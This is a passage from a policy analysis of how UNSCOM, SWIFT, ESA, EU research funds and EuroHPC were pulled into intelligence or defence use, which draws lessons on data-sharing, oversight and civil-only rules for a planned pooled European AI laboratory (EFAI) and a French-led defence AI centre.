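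Butler's denials are harder to reconcile with the rest of the record. "Are we spies? Absolutely not!" he told reporters, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999). By UN accounts, he also told Annan's aides that he knew of no eavesdropping under cover of inspections. But the Americans named him as one of the two people at UNSCOM allowed to read the intercepts. He may have meant only what he told Gellman, that he had never approved help for one country's private purposes. When he learned of the alleged antennas, he reportedly said in private that if it was all true, he and Ekéus had been "played for suckers".

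The US government said that it had helped UNSCOM as UN resolutions asked it to, and that anything else it learned was a bonus. One intelligence official asked whether his colleagues were supposed to put their fingers in their ears. This defence is reasonable for the first operation, because the same guards protected both the weapons and the president. It doesn't cover the antennas, if they existed, because UNSCOM neither knew about them nor benefited from them. The White House nevertheless said in March that "everything" the United States did was to support UNSCOM, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq*.

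Iraq had called the inspectors American spies for years. An Iraqi ambassador now said the accusations proved his country's grievances were justified, according to the Irish Times' *UN must `act firmly' on US spy charges*. But Iraq had also concealed weapons, including its entire biological programme until 1995. Gellman concluded that UNSCOM was right about Iraqi concealment and Iraq was right about espionage.

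### How UNSCOM ended

The revelations alone do not explain UNSCOM's end, though Vest and Madsen write that they "ultimately killed" it. Iraq had banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, months before the first disclosure. China, France and Russia were angry about the bombing and about Butler's leadership, and wanted to lift sanctions and rely on monitoring. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* judged only that the reports "may have" fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility.

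The disclosures were also used in a dispute that was already under way. Some of Annan's advisers admitted to Gellman that he was airing his concerns partly to push Butler to resign. Butler announced in early February that he would not seek another term, but Russia wanted further changes. The disclosures probably removed any chance that UNSCOM could return to Iraq in its old form. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), with China, France and Russia abstaining.

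### How much the inspectors needed national intelligence

UNSCOM would have found far less if it had remedied this by refusing members' intelligence altogether. The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992) argued that the inspectors' success had "always depended" on things like a defector's tip or a satellite photograph. Amorim's *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the panels established* (1999) reports that UNSCOM destroyed or accounted for 817 of Iraq's 819 imported long-range missiles, and supervised or certified the disposal of over 88,000 chemical munitions. Amorim, a Brazilian ambassador, led the review that the Council had ordered in January, and his panel wanted the UN to use aerial and satellite images as fully as possible.

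This argument is strong for photographs and tips, but weaker for eavesdropping. The recordings included warnings that inspectors were on their way and orders to hide material, which would have been extremely useful on the day. But the recordings had to go abroad for decoding, and the results came back too late to help an inspection. Inspectors mainly learned from them how the concealment worked. According to Gellman, the hidden antennas produced nothing for UNSCOM. UNSCOM could have gone without the operations that harmed it most and still kept much of the intelligence it needed.

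Amorim's panel recommended that the relationship with intelligence providers be "one-way only". It thought members would share more if they trusted the organisation to keep secrets. A government that got nothing back might stop giving information, but the United States had a reason to give anyway, because it wanted Iraq disarmed.

### UNMOVIC's rules and their short trial

UNMOVIC's organisational plan (United Nations, 2000) adopted that recommendation. The commission would accept intelligence from governments and give none in return. Only the chairman and one office would receive it, and the head of that office would share sensitive information only with the chairman and people the chairman named. Most staff would be UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. CERN has a similar rule for its staff. UNMOVIC could use experts paid by their governments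 only in special circumstances and if the chairman expressly approved. It would also install and maintain all its own equipment. If UNSCOM had done this, outside technicians would have found it harder to hide anything in the camera relays.

The one-way rule has a gap, because the plan allows "dialogue" with governments in which UNMOVIC can ask for clarification and indicate what interests it. A government asked about a particular factory learns that the inspectors suspect something there. The staffing rule also led to the loss of years of experience, because UNSCOM's experts had to compete for the new jobs and about two thirds of its professional staff had left by April 2000.

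These staffing rules got only a brief test. They were not enough to win Iraq's consent, and it refused to admit UNMOVIC for nearly three years. UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, told the Security Council in a report reposted by 1EarthMedia that Iraq gave way in September 2002 because of appeals from Annan and Arab states and pressure from the United States and others. The inspectors returned in November 2002 and left the following March, shortly before the American-led invasion.

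No scandal like UNSCOM's is known from those four months, but this is weak evidence that the rules worked, because UNSCOM's eavesdropping ran for about three years before newspapers exposed it. Staffing rules also could not stop member states from spying on the UN from outside, as the United States and other Western countries reportedly did before the Iraq War.

### Intelligence work without a request

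UNSCOM became involved with national intelligence services by accepting, with good reason, a series of offers of help. It needed photographs, then scanners, then safer scanners, and each time a government supplied them. The same could happen to a pooled AI body even if its council had to vote on every security request, because a member's offer to lend an engineer or a server isn't a request and so wouldn't require a vote.

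EFAI, for example, plans to borrow staff and computing from its members. A larger body would also need to protect its model weights from theft, and a member's intelligence service might offer to monitor its network for intruders. The offer would be sensible, but the service could probably also see which ministries use the models, and perhaps what they ask. An engineer on loan who maintains the usage logs could copy them without asking anyone. The body can reduce these risks by employing such people itself, as UNMOVIC did, and by having staff from several countries check the equipment a member installs.

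A one-way rule would need adapting, since the body exists to give its members models, but the rule could still apply to information about users. If a member warned that a customer was a front for hackers, the body could investigate and close the account without handing over the customer's prompts. The member would then argue, plausibly, that it needs the prompts to find the hackers' other targets. The difficulty, as with the Iraqi guards, is that the same records would serve both the body's own safety and a member's intelligence service.

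If the council decides to share such records, it matters who keeps the originals. After March 1998 the raw recordings went straight to the NSA, and UNSCOM could not check what the US government had held back. An AI developer that stores its own logs and tracks every copy it shares could at least tell its other members what one of them had received.

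## SWIFT: a member-owned network compelled to serve counterterrorism

The US Treasury got SWIFT's payment records by serving written legal orders, whereas American agencies got inside UNSCOM by offering it help. SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, is a Belgian cooperative owned by banks. It carries the payment instructions they send each other, and by 2013 it served more than 10,000 institutions in about 200 countries, according to *European data protection authorities investigate bank data security* (2013). States would own a pooled AI body, but like SWIFT's members, they would share one system with computers in more than one host state.

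### Why investigators wanted the messages

SWIFT carries payment messages between banks but does not move the money. When a customer in Hamburg pays someone in Jakarta, the first bank sends the second a message with the names, account numbers and amount, and the banks settle through accounts they hold with each other. An investigator with one suspect's name can use these messages to find out who paid the suspect and whom else those people paid. Each bank has this information about its own customers, but SWIFT had it for thousands of banks.

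The CIA reportedly found a covert way into SWIFT's network in the late 1990s. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA wanted to expand this surveillance, while the Treasury wanted a legal basis for it, and the Treasury prevailed. *SWIFT en het American Terrorist Finance Tracking Program* explains that the Treasury relied on statutes and executive orders that allowed it to pursue people who fund terrorism. The resulting Terrorist Finance Tracking Program was secret.

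SWIFT kept its messages on two identical servers, one in Europe and one in the United States, so even a payment from Hamburg to Madrid left a copy in America. The Treasury served the American data centre with administrative subpoenas, which an agency can issue without a judge's approval. The Treasury didn't need Belgium's consent either.

The subpoenas called for broad categories of messages, not just those of named suspects. The Treasury loaded the messages onto its own system and searched them there, so the rules for searching mattered more than the rules for handing data over. SWIFT complied but negotiated the search rules. The Treasury agreed to use the data only against terrorism, to let an outside auditor check the searches, and to let SWIFT's representatives watch them and stop any that looked improper. SWIFT reportedly considered withdrawing in 2003, and American officials persuaded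 it to stay partly by tightening the controls. SWIFT probably had this much leverage because a court fight would have exposed the programme.

### The disclosure and the privacy findings

The New York Times revealed the programme in June 2006. That September, Belgium's privacy commission concluded that SWIFT was caught between American and European law, but had also made "a number of errors of judgement" in handling the subpoenas. EDRi's *SWIFT found in breach of Belgian laws* quotes the commission as saying SWIFT should have followed Belgian rules on notifying people and on sending personal data outside the EU. According to a summary by the privacy company MineOS, a joint opinion by European data protection authorities also found several breaches.

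Nobody stopped the transfers to the American counterterrorism programme, even though the regulator in Belgium, SWIFT's home state, had found them illegal. Prime Minister Guy Verhofstadt said that his government would not go to court over them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Belgian Panel Finds SWIFT Deal With U.S. Violates EU Privacy Law*.

SWIFT (2006) replied that the subpoenas were lawful and mandatory and covered only a subset of its messages. It also said the commission was wrong to treat it as a "data controller". Under European law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data and has most of the legal duties, while a processor only handles the data for someone else. SWIFT saw itself as a carrier working for the banks. That fairly describes its ordinary business, but it less accurately describes SWIFT's role in negotiating how a foreign government could search the data.

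In December 2008, after a longer review, the same Belgian commission cleared SWIFT. According to SWIFT (2008), the commission accepted that SWIFT had to obey lawful US subpoenas and found that SWIFT had acted prudently and diligently. SWIFT's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program* notes that two months later the European Commission confirmed the Treasury had respected its safeguards from the start. By then the Treasury had made written commitments to the EU, and SWIFT was changing where it stored its data.

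### Moving the data out of reach

On 1 January 2010 SWIFT split its network into two zones, one in the EU and one in the United States, and stopped copying all European messages to the American server. The US government could no longer get those messages by ordering SWIFT's American branch to hand over its data, so it needed an agreement with the EU.

EU governments had signed an interim agreement on 30 November 2009, a day before the Lisbon Treaty gave the European Parliament a veto over such agreements. The Greens/EFA group in the Parliament complained in *EU-US bank data transfers* (2010) that the other EU institutions were bypassing the Parliament. In February 2010 the Parliament rejected the agreement. The Council, which represents the governments, then had to end it "forthwith", according to the text reproduced in Statewatch's *EU-USA*.

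The European Commission soon sought a mandate for new talks and hoped to finish them by the summer to limit gaps in security. In May, members of the Parliament warned that a new deal must avoid transfers of "bulk data" until Europe could process the data itself, according to EUbusiness's *"Bulk data" transfers to the US against EU law, warn MEPs* (2010). The Parliament accepted a revised agreement on 8 July, and it came into force on 1 August. The new agreement added European checks, but SWIFT still sends the Treasury data in bulk.

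SWIFT's owners, headquarters and business hardly changed. Moving one set of records was enough to make the United States negotiate for data it could previously order SWIFT to hand over. The United States kept its power over messages in the American zone, and the Treasury's system still holds some of those messages too.

### How a request and a search work

The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022), which covers December 2018 to November 2021, describes two separate checks.

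One check applies before any data leaves Europe. About once a month the Treasury asks SWIFT for four weeks of messages of certain types from certain regions. It sends a copy of the request, with its reasons, to Europol, the EU's police agency, which must verify that the request is as narrow as possible. If Europol confirms this, SWIFT has to deliver the data. Europol never sees the messages. The Treasury doesn't request transfers within the Single Euro Payments Area, the scheme for ordinary euro payments. Its requests follow each other so closely that it gets an almost continuous supply of the messages it does ask for.

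The other check applies to searches. An analyst has to enter information linking the target to terrorism before the system will run a search. Three overseers from SWIFT and one appointed by the European Commission work inside the Treasury, where they can see every search, demand more justification for it and block it. They check most searches as they happen and the rest within a working day, and the Treasury passes on nothing from a search until they have finished checking it.

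Investigators may use a search result from the SWIFT data as a lead but not as evidence in a criminal trial, so they must obtain the evidence another way. The Treasury must delete messages within five years if no search has extracted them. European police can ask the Treasury to run searches for them if they have reason to believe that the target is linked to terrorism.

### What the reviewers found

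Europol received 33 requests in those three years and approved all of them, taking two days on average. It never had to ask for more information. The Commission attributes this to better paperwork, which had grown to an average of 136 pages per request. But a 2019 inspection by the EU's data protection supervisor led to a call to make changes from one month's request to the next easier to see. The perfect approval record could reflect careful requests or lenient checks by Europol.

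Europol also has a stake in the outcome. It receives almost half of the leads from all searches, so turning down a request could hurt its own investigations. Europol both cooperates with the Americans on threats and verifies their requests, though the Commission insists that the two roles must stay separate.

The overseers' record is better evidence of independent checking. They verified all 29,807 searches, queried 697 and blocked 114 (about one in 260) as too broad. They also declined to approve some European requests. Of the 508 European requests that the Treasury received, 44 needed more information to establish a link to terrorism. The other 464 went ahead, and 262 of them produced leads.

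| | January 2016 to November 2018 | December 2018 to November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Average searches per month | 1,115 | 828 |
| European requests for searches | 402 | 508 |
| Responses with leads | 292 | 262 |
| Leads in those responses | 70,439 | 47,845 |

The number of searches fell partly because Treasury staff worked from home during the pandemic. A "lead" summarizes one relevant transaction, so the totals sound more impressive than they are. One Treasury report to Europol contained 507 leads. The Treasury also volunteered 10,884 leads to European authorities.

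The joint review was a fairly light check. The European team had four members, two of them from data protection authorities. They examined 20 searches and found no violation, but the Treasury withheld some details because investigations were under way. The Treasury also read the report before publication to identify classified or sensitive information. The team recorded one lapse, in which a copy of raw data that analysts could not search was kept past the five-year limit, until September 2020.

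Messages that analysts open for a few seconds and then close count as "extracted", so the five-year limit doesn't cover them. The reviewers got no assurance that the Treasury ever deletes these messages, though it was working on a technical fix. No European had asked through a national authority whether the Treasury had respected their rights, so the procedure for such requests remained untested.

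### Whether the programme is worth it

Defenders of the programme can cite particular investigations. EU Reporter's *#SecurityUnion* describes leads that helped after the attacks in Stockholm, Barcelona and Turku, and the Commission also cites cases involving support networks for fighters who travelled to Syria. Even when a search finds nothing, police can learn that a suspect avoids the banking system. An American watchdog, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, concluded in 2020 that the programme was "thoughtfully designed", was valuable against terrorism and adequately protected privacy.

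Outsiders cannot tell how much data the Treasury collects to get these results, because it keeps the volumes secret. It argues that terrorists could use them to work out which message types and regions it covers. The Treasury also hears little about whether the leads helped. In the latest period, Europol passed on feedback about significant leads for only 15 responses. The examples show that the data can be useful, but officials chose them, and police who already have a suspect can often get records from that person's bank.

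The agreement faced its most serious challenge in 2013, when press reports alleged that the NSA was also tapping SWIFT directly. The Parliament voted to call for the agreement's suspension but could not suspend it itself, according to Out-Law. Jan Philipp Albrecht, a Green member, said the revelations made "a mockery" of the agreement (Greens/EFA's *NSA/SWIFT scandal*). The Dutch and Belgian data protection authorities opened an inquiry into whether outsiders could access the data. The Commission left the agreement in place.

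The Treasury has said that since 2010 no part of the US government has collected payment messages from SWIFT in the EU except under the agreement. The overseers cannot verify this. They are based at the Treasury and see searches on its system, so they could not detect a tap by the NSA. UNSCOM had the same problem with the alleged antennas, because rules for an official channel do not cover collection through an unofficial one.

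Outside supervision has also weakened since the latest review. Meyer (2025) reported that in January 2025 President Trump told three members of the American oversight board to resign. *Suspension of US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board investigations* (2025), a European Parliament question, asked whether Europeans' data was still safe to send to the United States, though it concerned transfers in general. The EU and the United States had agreed to hold the next joint review of the SWIFT programme in early 2024, but no report of it appears to be public. According to EuropaWire (2012), Cecilia Malmström, the commissioner responsible, had defended the programme by pointing to these regular reviews.

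Europe could reduce its dependence by searching its own data. The Commission had earlier considered a system to cover the payments inside the EU that the American programme misses, and in February 2026 it announced plans for a "Financial Data Retrieval System", according to eucrim's *Commission Presents New ProtectEU Counterterrorism Agenda*.

### From reading messages to cutting off banks

Governments later required SWIFT to cut off other countries' banks. In March 2012 the EU barred companies subject to its law from carrying financial messages for Iranian banks on its sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them. American senators had been preparing legislation that could have led to sanctions on SWIFT. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU ordered SWIFT to cut off seven Russian banks, and in June it added others, including Sberbank, Russia's largest bank.

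The tracking programme did not cause these decisions, which rested on different laws, but it had already involved SWIFT in security policy. SWIFT's reason for complying with the subpoenas, that it must obey the law where it operates, applied equally to a sanctions order. Disconnection was far more serious for the banks concerned than tracking, which left their payments running, because it took away the service they had joined for. Even the threat of disconnection gave a member reason to prepare to leave. Russia began building its own messaging system in 2014, when Western politicians first called for a cut-off.

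A further episode with Iran shows that market access, as well as servers, can give a government power over SWIFT. SWIFT reconnected many Iranian banks in 2016, after the nuclear deal. In November 2018 the United States reimposed its sanctions, which the EU opposed. SWIFT suspended some of the banks again, although EU law no longer required it to. SWIFT and the banks that own it had too much business in the United States to ignore American sanctions.

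### Who could compel an AI developer

In the tracking programme, whether a government could compel SWIFT or had to negotiate depended on where the computers were. A pooled AI body should expect each host state to be able to demand whatever the body stores on its territory. SWIFT's second server was a backup, and an AI developer will want backups too. Each extra copy of its usage logs or model weights may add a government that can demand them. Splitting the encrypted weights, as Forethought proposes, would help protect stored copies, but a data centre needs a usable copy to run the model.

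Moving the computers out of the United States also offers limited protection, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities require companies within US jurisdiction to produce data that they control abroad. If a jointly owned developer hired an American company to run its models, American authorities might still be able to obtain logs stored in Finland.

A treaty could give the body protection that SWIFT, as a company, lacked. Host states often promise intergovernmental organisations not to search their premises or seize their archives. EFAI's planned non-profit laboratory would probably need a special agreement to get the same promise. This immunity would help against a subpoena but would not stop covert collection, as the UN learned in Iraq.

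The subpoenas demanded records that SWIFT already had, and a demand for usage logs would be similar. An order to adapt a model for an army would require new work, and a government might need other forms of pressure, as the United States did with Anthropic. The body could protect its users by deleting logs early, but this would make it harder to detect misuse or enforce a civil-only rule.

If the body keeps its logs, it could appoint overseers who see each search and can block it, as in the SWIFT program. It should have requests vetted by someone who doesn't receive the results, whereas Europol did both. It could also search the logs on its own machines and hand over only the matching entries, which would avoid the bulk transfers that the European Parliament objected to in 2010.

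## Europe: civil research programmes opened to defence

European governments have been loosening civil-only rules in public, through ministers' resolutions and draft laws. They have done so in a space agency, a research fund and perhaps a body that runs shared supercomputers. The US Treasury, by contrast, began using SWIFT's records in secret, and American agencies secretly listened in on Iraq.

### ESA: a defence task under an unchanged treaty

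The European Space Agency (ESA) still operates under its 1975 convention, which commits it to cooperation "for exclusively peaceful purposes". In November 2025 ministers from its member states met in Bremen and gave it an explicit role in security and defence. They pledged a record €22.1 billion for the next three years, including more than €1 billion for European Resilience from Space, a new programme that covers reconnaissance images, navigation and secure communications for governments, including their armed forces.

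The ministers used a resolution instead of amending the convention, which would have required every member state's acceptance, as at CERN. A resolution was enough provided that members accepted that defence work can be peaceful. This is close to the United States' interpretation of "peaceful" as "non-aggressive", which it had defended since the Cold War. ESA's management had reached a similar conclusion in a 2003 position paper, more than twenty years before ministers committed substantial funding on that basis.

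Inmarsat also changed its practice by reinterpreting the word "peaceful". Reinterpretation would be much harder at CERN, because its treaty rules out "work for military requirements". Whether or not a reconnaissance system for armies counts as peaceful, it clearly meets a military requirement. A pooled AI body that wants a lasting civil-only rule should therefore consider the rule's wording as carefully as the majority needed to amend it.

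ESA had already come close to defence work by helping to develop satellites for two EU programmes, Galileo and Copernicus. Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, is under civil control, but it has an encrypted signal for government-authorised users, who can include armed forces. Copernicus observes the Earth, mostly for uses such as farming and climate science, but it also has a security service that supports border surveillance, ship monitoring and EU missions abroad.

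Members could also withhold Galileo's encrypted signal from a state that left the EU. Britain had contributed about £1.2 billion to the system, but as it prepared to leave, the EU shut British companies out of work on the secure signal. In 2018 Britain gave up its plan to use Galileo for defence. A state that left a pooled AI body could similarly lose access to the most valuable models after helping to pay for them.

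Austria, Ireland and Switzerland are neutral members of ESA, and they can decline to fund a defence programme without having to block it. Every member has to pay for the science programme and the agency's basic activities, but most other programmes are optional, and a member that declares it isn't interested in one pays nothing towards it.

The separation is incomplete because an optional programme can still use engineers and facilities that all the members support. An AI developer would have a greater problem of this kind if it charged only the interested members for adapting a model for a navy, because the adapted model would still depend on training that all the members supported.

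### Research grants: civil, military and both

The EU began the current budget period by funding civil and defence research separately, a separation people often suggest for AI. Horizon Europe, its research programme for 2021 to 2027, has an "exclusive focus on civil applications" under Article 7 of its regulation, while the European Defence Fund pays for defence research. The civil rule concerns a project's purpose, so an army may still use the results, as it may use CERN's.

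In January 2024 the European Commission published a white paper with three options for supporting research on technologies with both civil and military uses. The EU could keep its separate civil and defence research funds and improve the links between them, drop the exclusively civil focus in parts of the next research programme, or create a third fund for dual-use work. Many universities preferred to keep the existing separation. Researchers who object to mixing civil and defence research worry about secrecy, export controls on their results and restrictions on foreign colleagues, and some don't want to do military work. In July 2025 the Commission nevertheless proposed to admit dual-use projects to the next programme, which is due to run from 2028 to 2034.

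Research ministers broadly supported the idea on 30 September 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European ministers in favour of implementing dual-use projects in Horizon Europe programme*. Estonia's Kristina Kallas pointed out that Europe already lagged in innovation, and said, "We should not add a defence research gap on top of it". Ireland's James Lawless spoke of getting the most out of research spending. The ministers also wanted safeguards:

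| Concern | What ministers asked for |
|---|---|
| Civil and military aims could become confused | Transparency and respect for the EU's values |
| Dual-use projects attract hostile states | Better protection of research data, and ethical guidelines |
| Some results are classified or hard to export | Agreements that separate classified from unclassified parts and say who handles licences and embargoes |
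| Foreign partners could gain sensitive knowledge | A clear framework for cooperation with countries outside the EU |

The two neutral states quoted did not reject the change. Austria's Eva-Maria Holzleitner asked for caution and strong support for peacebuilding research. Lithuania's minister mainly wanted less paperwork and suggested learning from the "mini-omnibus", a package of amendments meant to let existing EU budget programmes support rearmament.

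Romania's request to separate classified and unclassified parts would be especially difficult to meet in an AI project. A satellite project can put a secret sensor in one contract and the rest of the spacecraft in another. But if a developer trains a model on classified reports, the finished model may reproduce some of their contents, so the developer would probably have to treat the whole adapted model as classified, even if the original model was public.

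The conditions that Agence Europe reports do not settle who would decide whether a particular dual-use project is acceptable, which was also the main dispute over the space station. A research fund can avoid some of this difficulty because independent experts already review its projects one at a time, and a researcher who objects can usually work on a different project. In a pooled AI body, by contrast, many users would rely on the same model.

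The exclusive civil focus remains the general rule for Horizon Europe, which runs until the end of 2027. But in November 2025 the Parliament and the member states agreed on a version of the mini-omnibus, which the Commission had designed partly to let the programme's start-up fund invest in defence technology. Discussion of the next budget has since gone further than admitting dual-use work. *Europe's dual-use challenge* (2026), an article from the European Parliament's science communication service, the European Science-Media Hub, reports that a forthcoming publication suggests the EU should consider *prioritising* technologies with both civil and military uses.

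### EuroHPC: who may use the shared supercomputers

The EU and participating states buy and run supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. Its 2021 regulation opened these machines to public and private users, mainly for publicly funded research, public-sector applications and innovation by small companies. Some of the Joint Undertaking's money comes from Horizon Europe, and research paid for with that money must follow Horizon's rule that projects focus only on civil applications.

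That rule covers only part of EuroHPC's work. The Commission's proposal to amend the regulation, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Artikelen bij COM(2025)414* (2025), set the EU's contribution at up to €3.97 billion. Horizon Europe would provide up to €1.66 billion of this, or about 42%. The rest would come from two programmes for digital technology and infrastructure, which have their own rules.

The amendment came into force on 20 January 2026. Its main purpose was to let EuroHPC support "AI gigafactories", data centres large enough to train and run very large models. A gigafactory could have more than 100,000 advanced chips, compared with 25,000 in the largest existing "AI factory", and would cost an estimated €3 billion to €5 billion, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025). The Commission had planned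 to invite bids in early 2026, but the call for seven gigafactories opened only on 30 July, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

Under its proposed mission statement, EuroHPC would promote European technology in systems that address "scientific, societal, environmental, industrial as well as security use needs". A November 2025 summary of the member states' main changes to the proposal doesn't mention this passage, so it probably survived. "Security" might mean defence, policing or the protection of power grids. The passage concerns the systems that European technology should go into and gives nobody a right to computing time, but a defence ministry that wanted time could still argue that security is part of EuroHPC's mission.

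Under the Commission's proposal, the EU would pay up to 17% of the cost of an AI gigafactory's computing equipment, or buy an equivalent amount of computing time. One or more states would contribute at least as much, and a consortium, mainly of companies, would cover the rest. The EU and the states would each get access in proportion to what they paid. The member states later changed how the EU and governments jointly buy computing time, but kept the 17% limit.

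EuroHPC's governing board would set the conditions for the EU's share of the computing time. Under the proposal, users from "entities governed by public law" would pay nothing. A defence ministry is normally such an entity, so its users would also get free time unless the board added a restriction. The European Commission's *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe’s AI and quantum capabilities* (2026) also lists "public authorities" among the future users, without separating civil from military ones.

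The board's conditions would apply to the EU's share of computing time, but a state would also have its own share. This resembles the space station, where each partner decided which uses of its own module were peaceful. France could argue that its army may use French hours even if the board keeps the EU's hours civil. Computing time is easier to divide than a model, because one user's hours need not contribute to another user's project. If Luxembourg's hours go to a hospital and France's go to an army, Luxembourg has not helped to train the army's model.

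The proposal includes two checks, but both leave room for military use to grow gradually. Each gigafactory would have a public governance body, made up of the Commission and the states that fund the gigafactory, which would have to approve any "significant change in the strategic purpose" in advance. Reserving half the machine for armies would surely require approval, but a series of small defence projects might not, even if they added up to the same thing after a few years. Each gigafactory would also have to provide an annual audit report and data on the use of the EU's hours. The requirement doesn't mention the states' hours, which armies would be most likely to use.

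The member states strengthened the rules on outsiders. Their text cites threats to the EU's "security and defence" as grounds for safeguards when companies or other organisations from non-participating countries want to join a gigafactory consortium. Defence is used here as a reason to restrict who may help run the machines, and the passage doesn't address whether a member's army may use them.

### EFAI: a new laboratory without a reported military rule

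The computing time that EFAI's seven founders are considering would keep only about a ninth as many chips running as a gigafactory would. The French presidency values the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion, according to Libnanews. Private partners have promised €800 million of this over five years, an average of €160 million a year.

Much of this funding isn't cash. The American chip company AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of the German retail group Schwarz, are among the founding partners, and they are providing a mixture of money, computing time and engineering support. The founders have not announced how much each company will give or how much of the support the laboratory will receive in cash. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes the aim as reducing reliance on American and Chinese providers. AMD's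 role shows how difficult this is, because the US government can restrict exports of American chips.

The laboratory's owner is to be a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a type of organisation that three or more member states can form under EU law. The consortium will also receive computing time provided at European level, and other states will be able to join. The laboratory should begin work in the second quarter of 2027.

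The accounts in Libnanews and in Super Express' *Polska rusza do wyścigu o sztuczną inteligencję. Powstanie europejskie super laboratorium* mention no rule allowing or barring military use. The question looks open for now, since the states have yet to set up the consortium and the laboratory, and the binding documents are therefore still to come. The official announcement, Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), presents the project as a way to advance European research in "sovereign" AI, but that term doesn't settle the question, because a government could argue that sovereignty includes being able to defend itself.

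The founders could set rules on defence use in the consortium's statutes or the laboratory's articles of association. These would be harder to change than a management policy, though how much harder would depend on the majority required. The founders could also restrict defence use in the model licences, which would apply to outside users as well as members. Such a restriction would be hard to enforce against an army that runs a downloaded model on a closed network.

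EFAI might also have to follow a civil rule because of the computers it uses. If Germany reserved time for EFAI at the computing centre of a university with a civil clause, the centre would probably require EFAI to respect the clause while using its machines. Time on European machines could also come with conditions. EFAI might then have to track which computers it used for each model, and a project could be allowed in one data centre but not in another. The founders could avoid this by agreeing on one rule before they combine their computing hours.

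An advisory committee will help to choose the laboratory's leaders, its first scientific directions and the rules for allocating public resources. Its members include Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck network in Germany and Piotr Sankowski, who heads the Polish research institute IDEAS. The researchers and entrepreneurs on it serve in a personal capacity and don't formally represent their governments. They could recommend limiting the laboratory to civil work, but the states would still control the consortium that owns it.

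The research EFAI has chosen could still have military uses. A model of the physical world predicts how a scene will change after an action, so it could help a robot stack boxes or a drone fly between buildings. France already has a possible customer, since its defence AI agency and the engineering school ENSTA created a laboratory for robotics and defence AI in February 2026, according to Clubic's *La France lance un centre international de l’IA de défense à Rennes* (2026).

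EFAI's founders say they want open science, but they also want to start companies when results have commercial value. If the laboratory keeps a model for a new company instead of publishing it, that company could sell it to a defence ministry without the laboratory doing any military work itself. A civil-only rule would need to specify whether it also binds spin-offs.

### A separate defence centre in Rennes

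On 12 November 2026, three weeks before EFAI's launch, the French armed forces ministry announced a military counterpart, the International Center for Artificial Intelligence in Defence (ICAID), which is due to open in Rennes in the summer of 2027. Neither its funding nor its membership was final at the time, according to CNA. Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden declared their intention to join at a conference on 19 and 20 November, according to UA.News' *Four countries intend to join AI center for defense*. The founding documents have not yet been written.

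France first planned ICAID as a NATO centre of excellence, a specialist centre that allied states run and NATO accredits. Britain, Germany and Italy supported the plan despite early American resistance, according to La Lettre's *Paris wins London and Berlin's backing for NATO AI centre in Brittany* (2026). But NATO has suspended the creation of such centres. France and its partners decided not to wait, but they still hope for accreditation later, according to Italpress' *Italia e altri quattro paesi europei insieme per la costituzione*. Britain was not among the four countries that said in November that they intended to join.

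ICAID will help armed forces choose, buy and evaluate AI systems. Le Monde Informatique's *Rennes va accueillir un centre international dédié à l'IA de défense* (2026) lists developing military AI as part of the centre's work, but Italpress reports more specifically that the centre will produce common standards and will not develop applications itself. Rear Admiral Vincent Sébastien, deputy director of France's defence AI agency, explained that coalition members need to be sure that whatever feeds into their decisions is reliable. If a Polish unit receives a target report from a German AI system, for instance, the unit's commander needs to know how often the system is wrong.

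| | EFAI | ICAID |
|---|---|---|
| States | Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland | France; Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden intend to join |
| Main product | Models, simulation and tools for science | Standards, evaluation methods and shared experience |
| Planned resources | Over €1 billion in the first phase, partly in kind | At least 34 specialists, 17 of them French; national contributions not yet agreed |
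| Planned start | Second quarter of 2027 | Summer 2027 |

France, Germany, Italy and Poland appear in both columns, so more than half of EFAI's founders would also have a common defence centre. If EFAI received a security request, it could then refer questions about military standards or reliability to Rennes. If EFAI's founders adopted a civil-only rule, researchers who don't want to do military work would be more comfortable joining, as would neutral states such as Austria or Ireland.

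### Whether a second body relieves the pressure

Separating civil and military bodies is most useful if the military body can meet the demand that the civil body refuses. CERN's members could build weapons in national laboratories, and Intelsat's members could launch military satellites. ICAID, as planned, will have neither a frontier model nor the resources to train one, so a defence ministry that wants a powerful model will have to get it elsewhere.

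ICAID might even increase the demand on EFAI. Its staff will help armies understand which AI systems work and how to use them. If they found that one of EFAI's models was better than anything a military supplier offered, ICAID's members would have a strong reason to ask for it. The same four governments could then raise the request in EFAI's consortium.

The French armed forces have another option in Mistral, a French AI company that signed a framework agreement with their ministry in January 2026 to supply all of them with generative AI. The defence AI agency manages the agreement. In June France declared military AI an "essential security interest", which allows faster purchasing under exceptional European rules. Defence Minister Catherine Vautrin said this could cut some timelines from months to weeks, according to Erkul Dayanç (2026). The policy defines military AI as AI built into systems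 that can use or suppress force, so a general model that only translates documents seems to fall outside that definition.

In France's case, having a capable domestic supplier probably reduces the pressure on EFAI more than ICAID does. Other members are less well placed. Luxembourg has no comparable frontier developer, and its defence ministry would depend on a foreign company if EFAI turned it down. Members could therefore disagree about a civil-only rule even if they all accepted its purpose, because refusal would harm some of them much more than others.

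States pool frontier AI development because it is expensive. That expense is also an argument against a separate developer for defence, which would need its own chips and many of the same scarce researchers. European ministers have already found it hard to defend similar duplication in research funding. The pressure to merge civil and defence work would probably be stronger if each training run cost billions.

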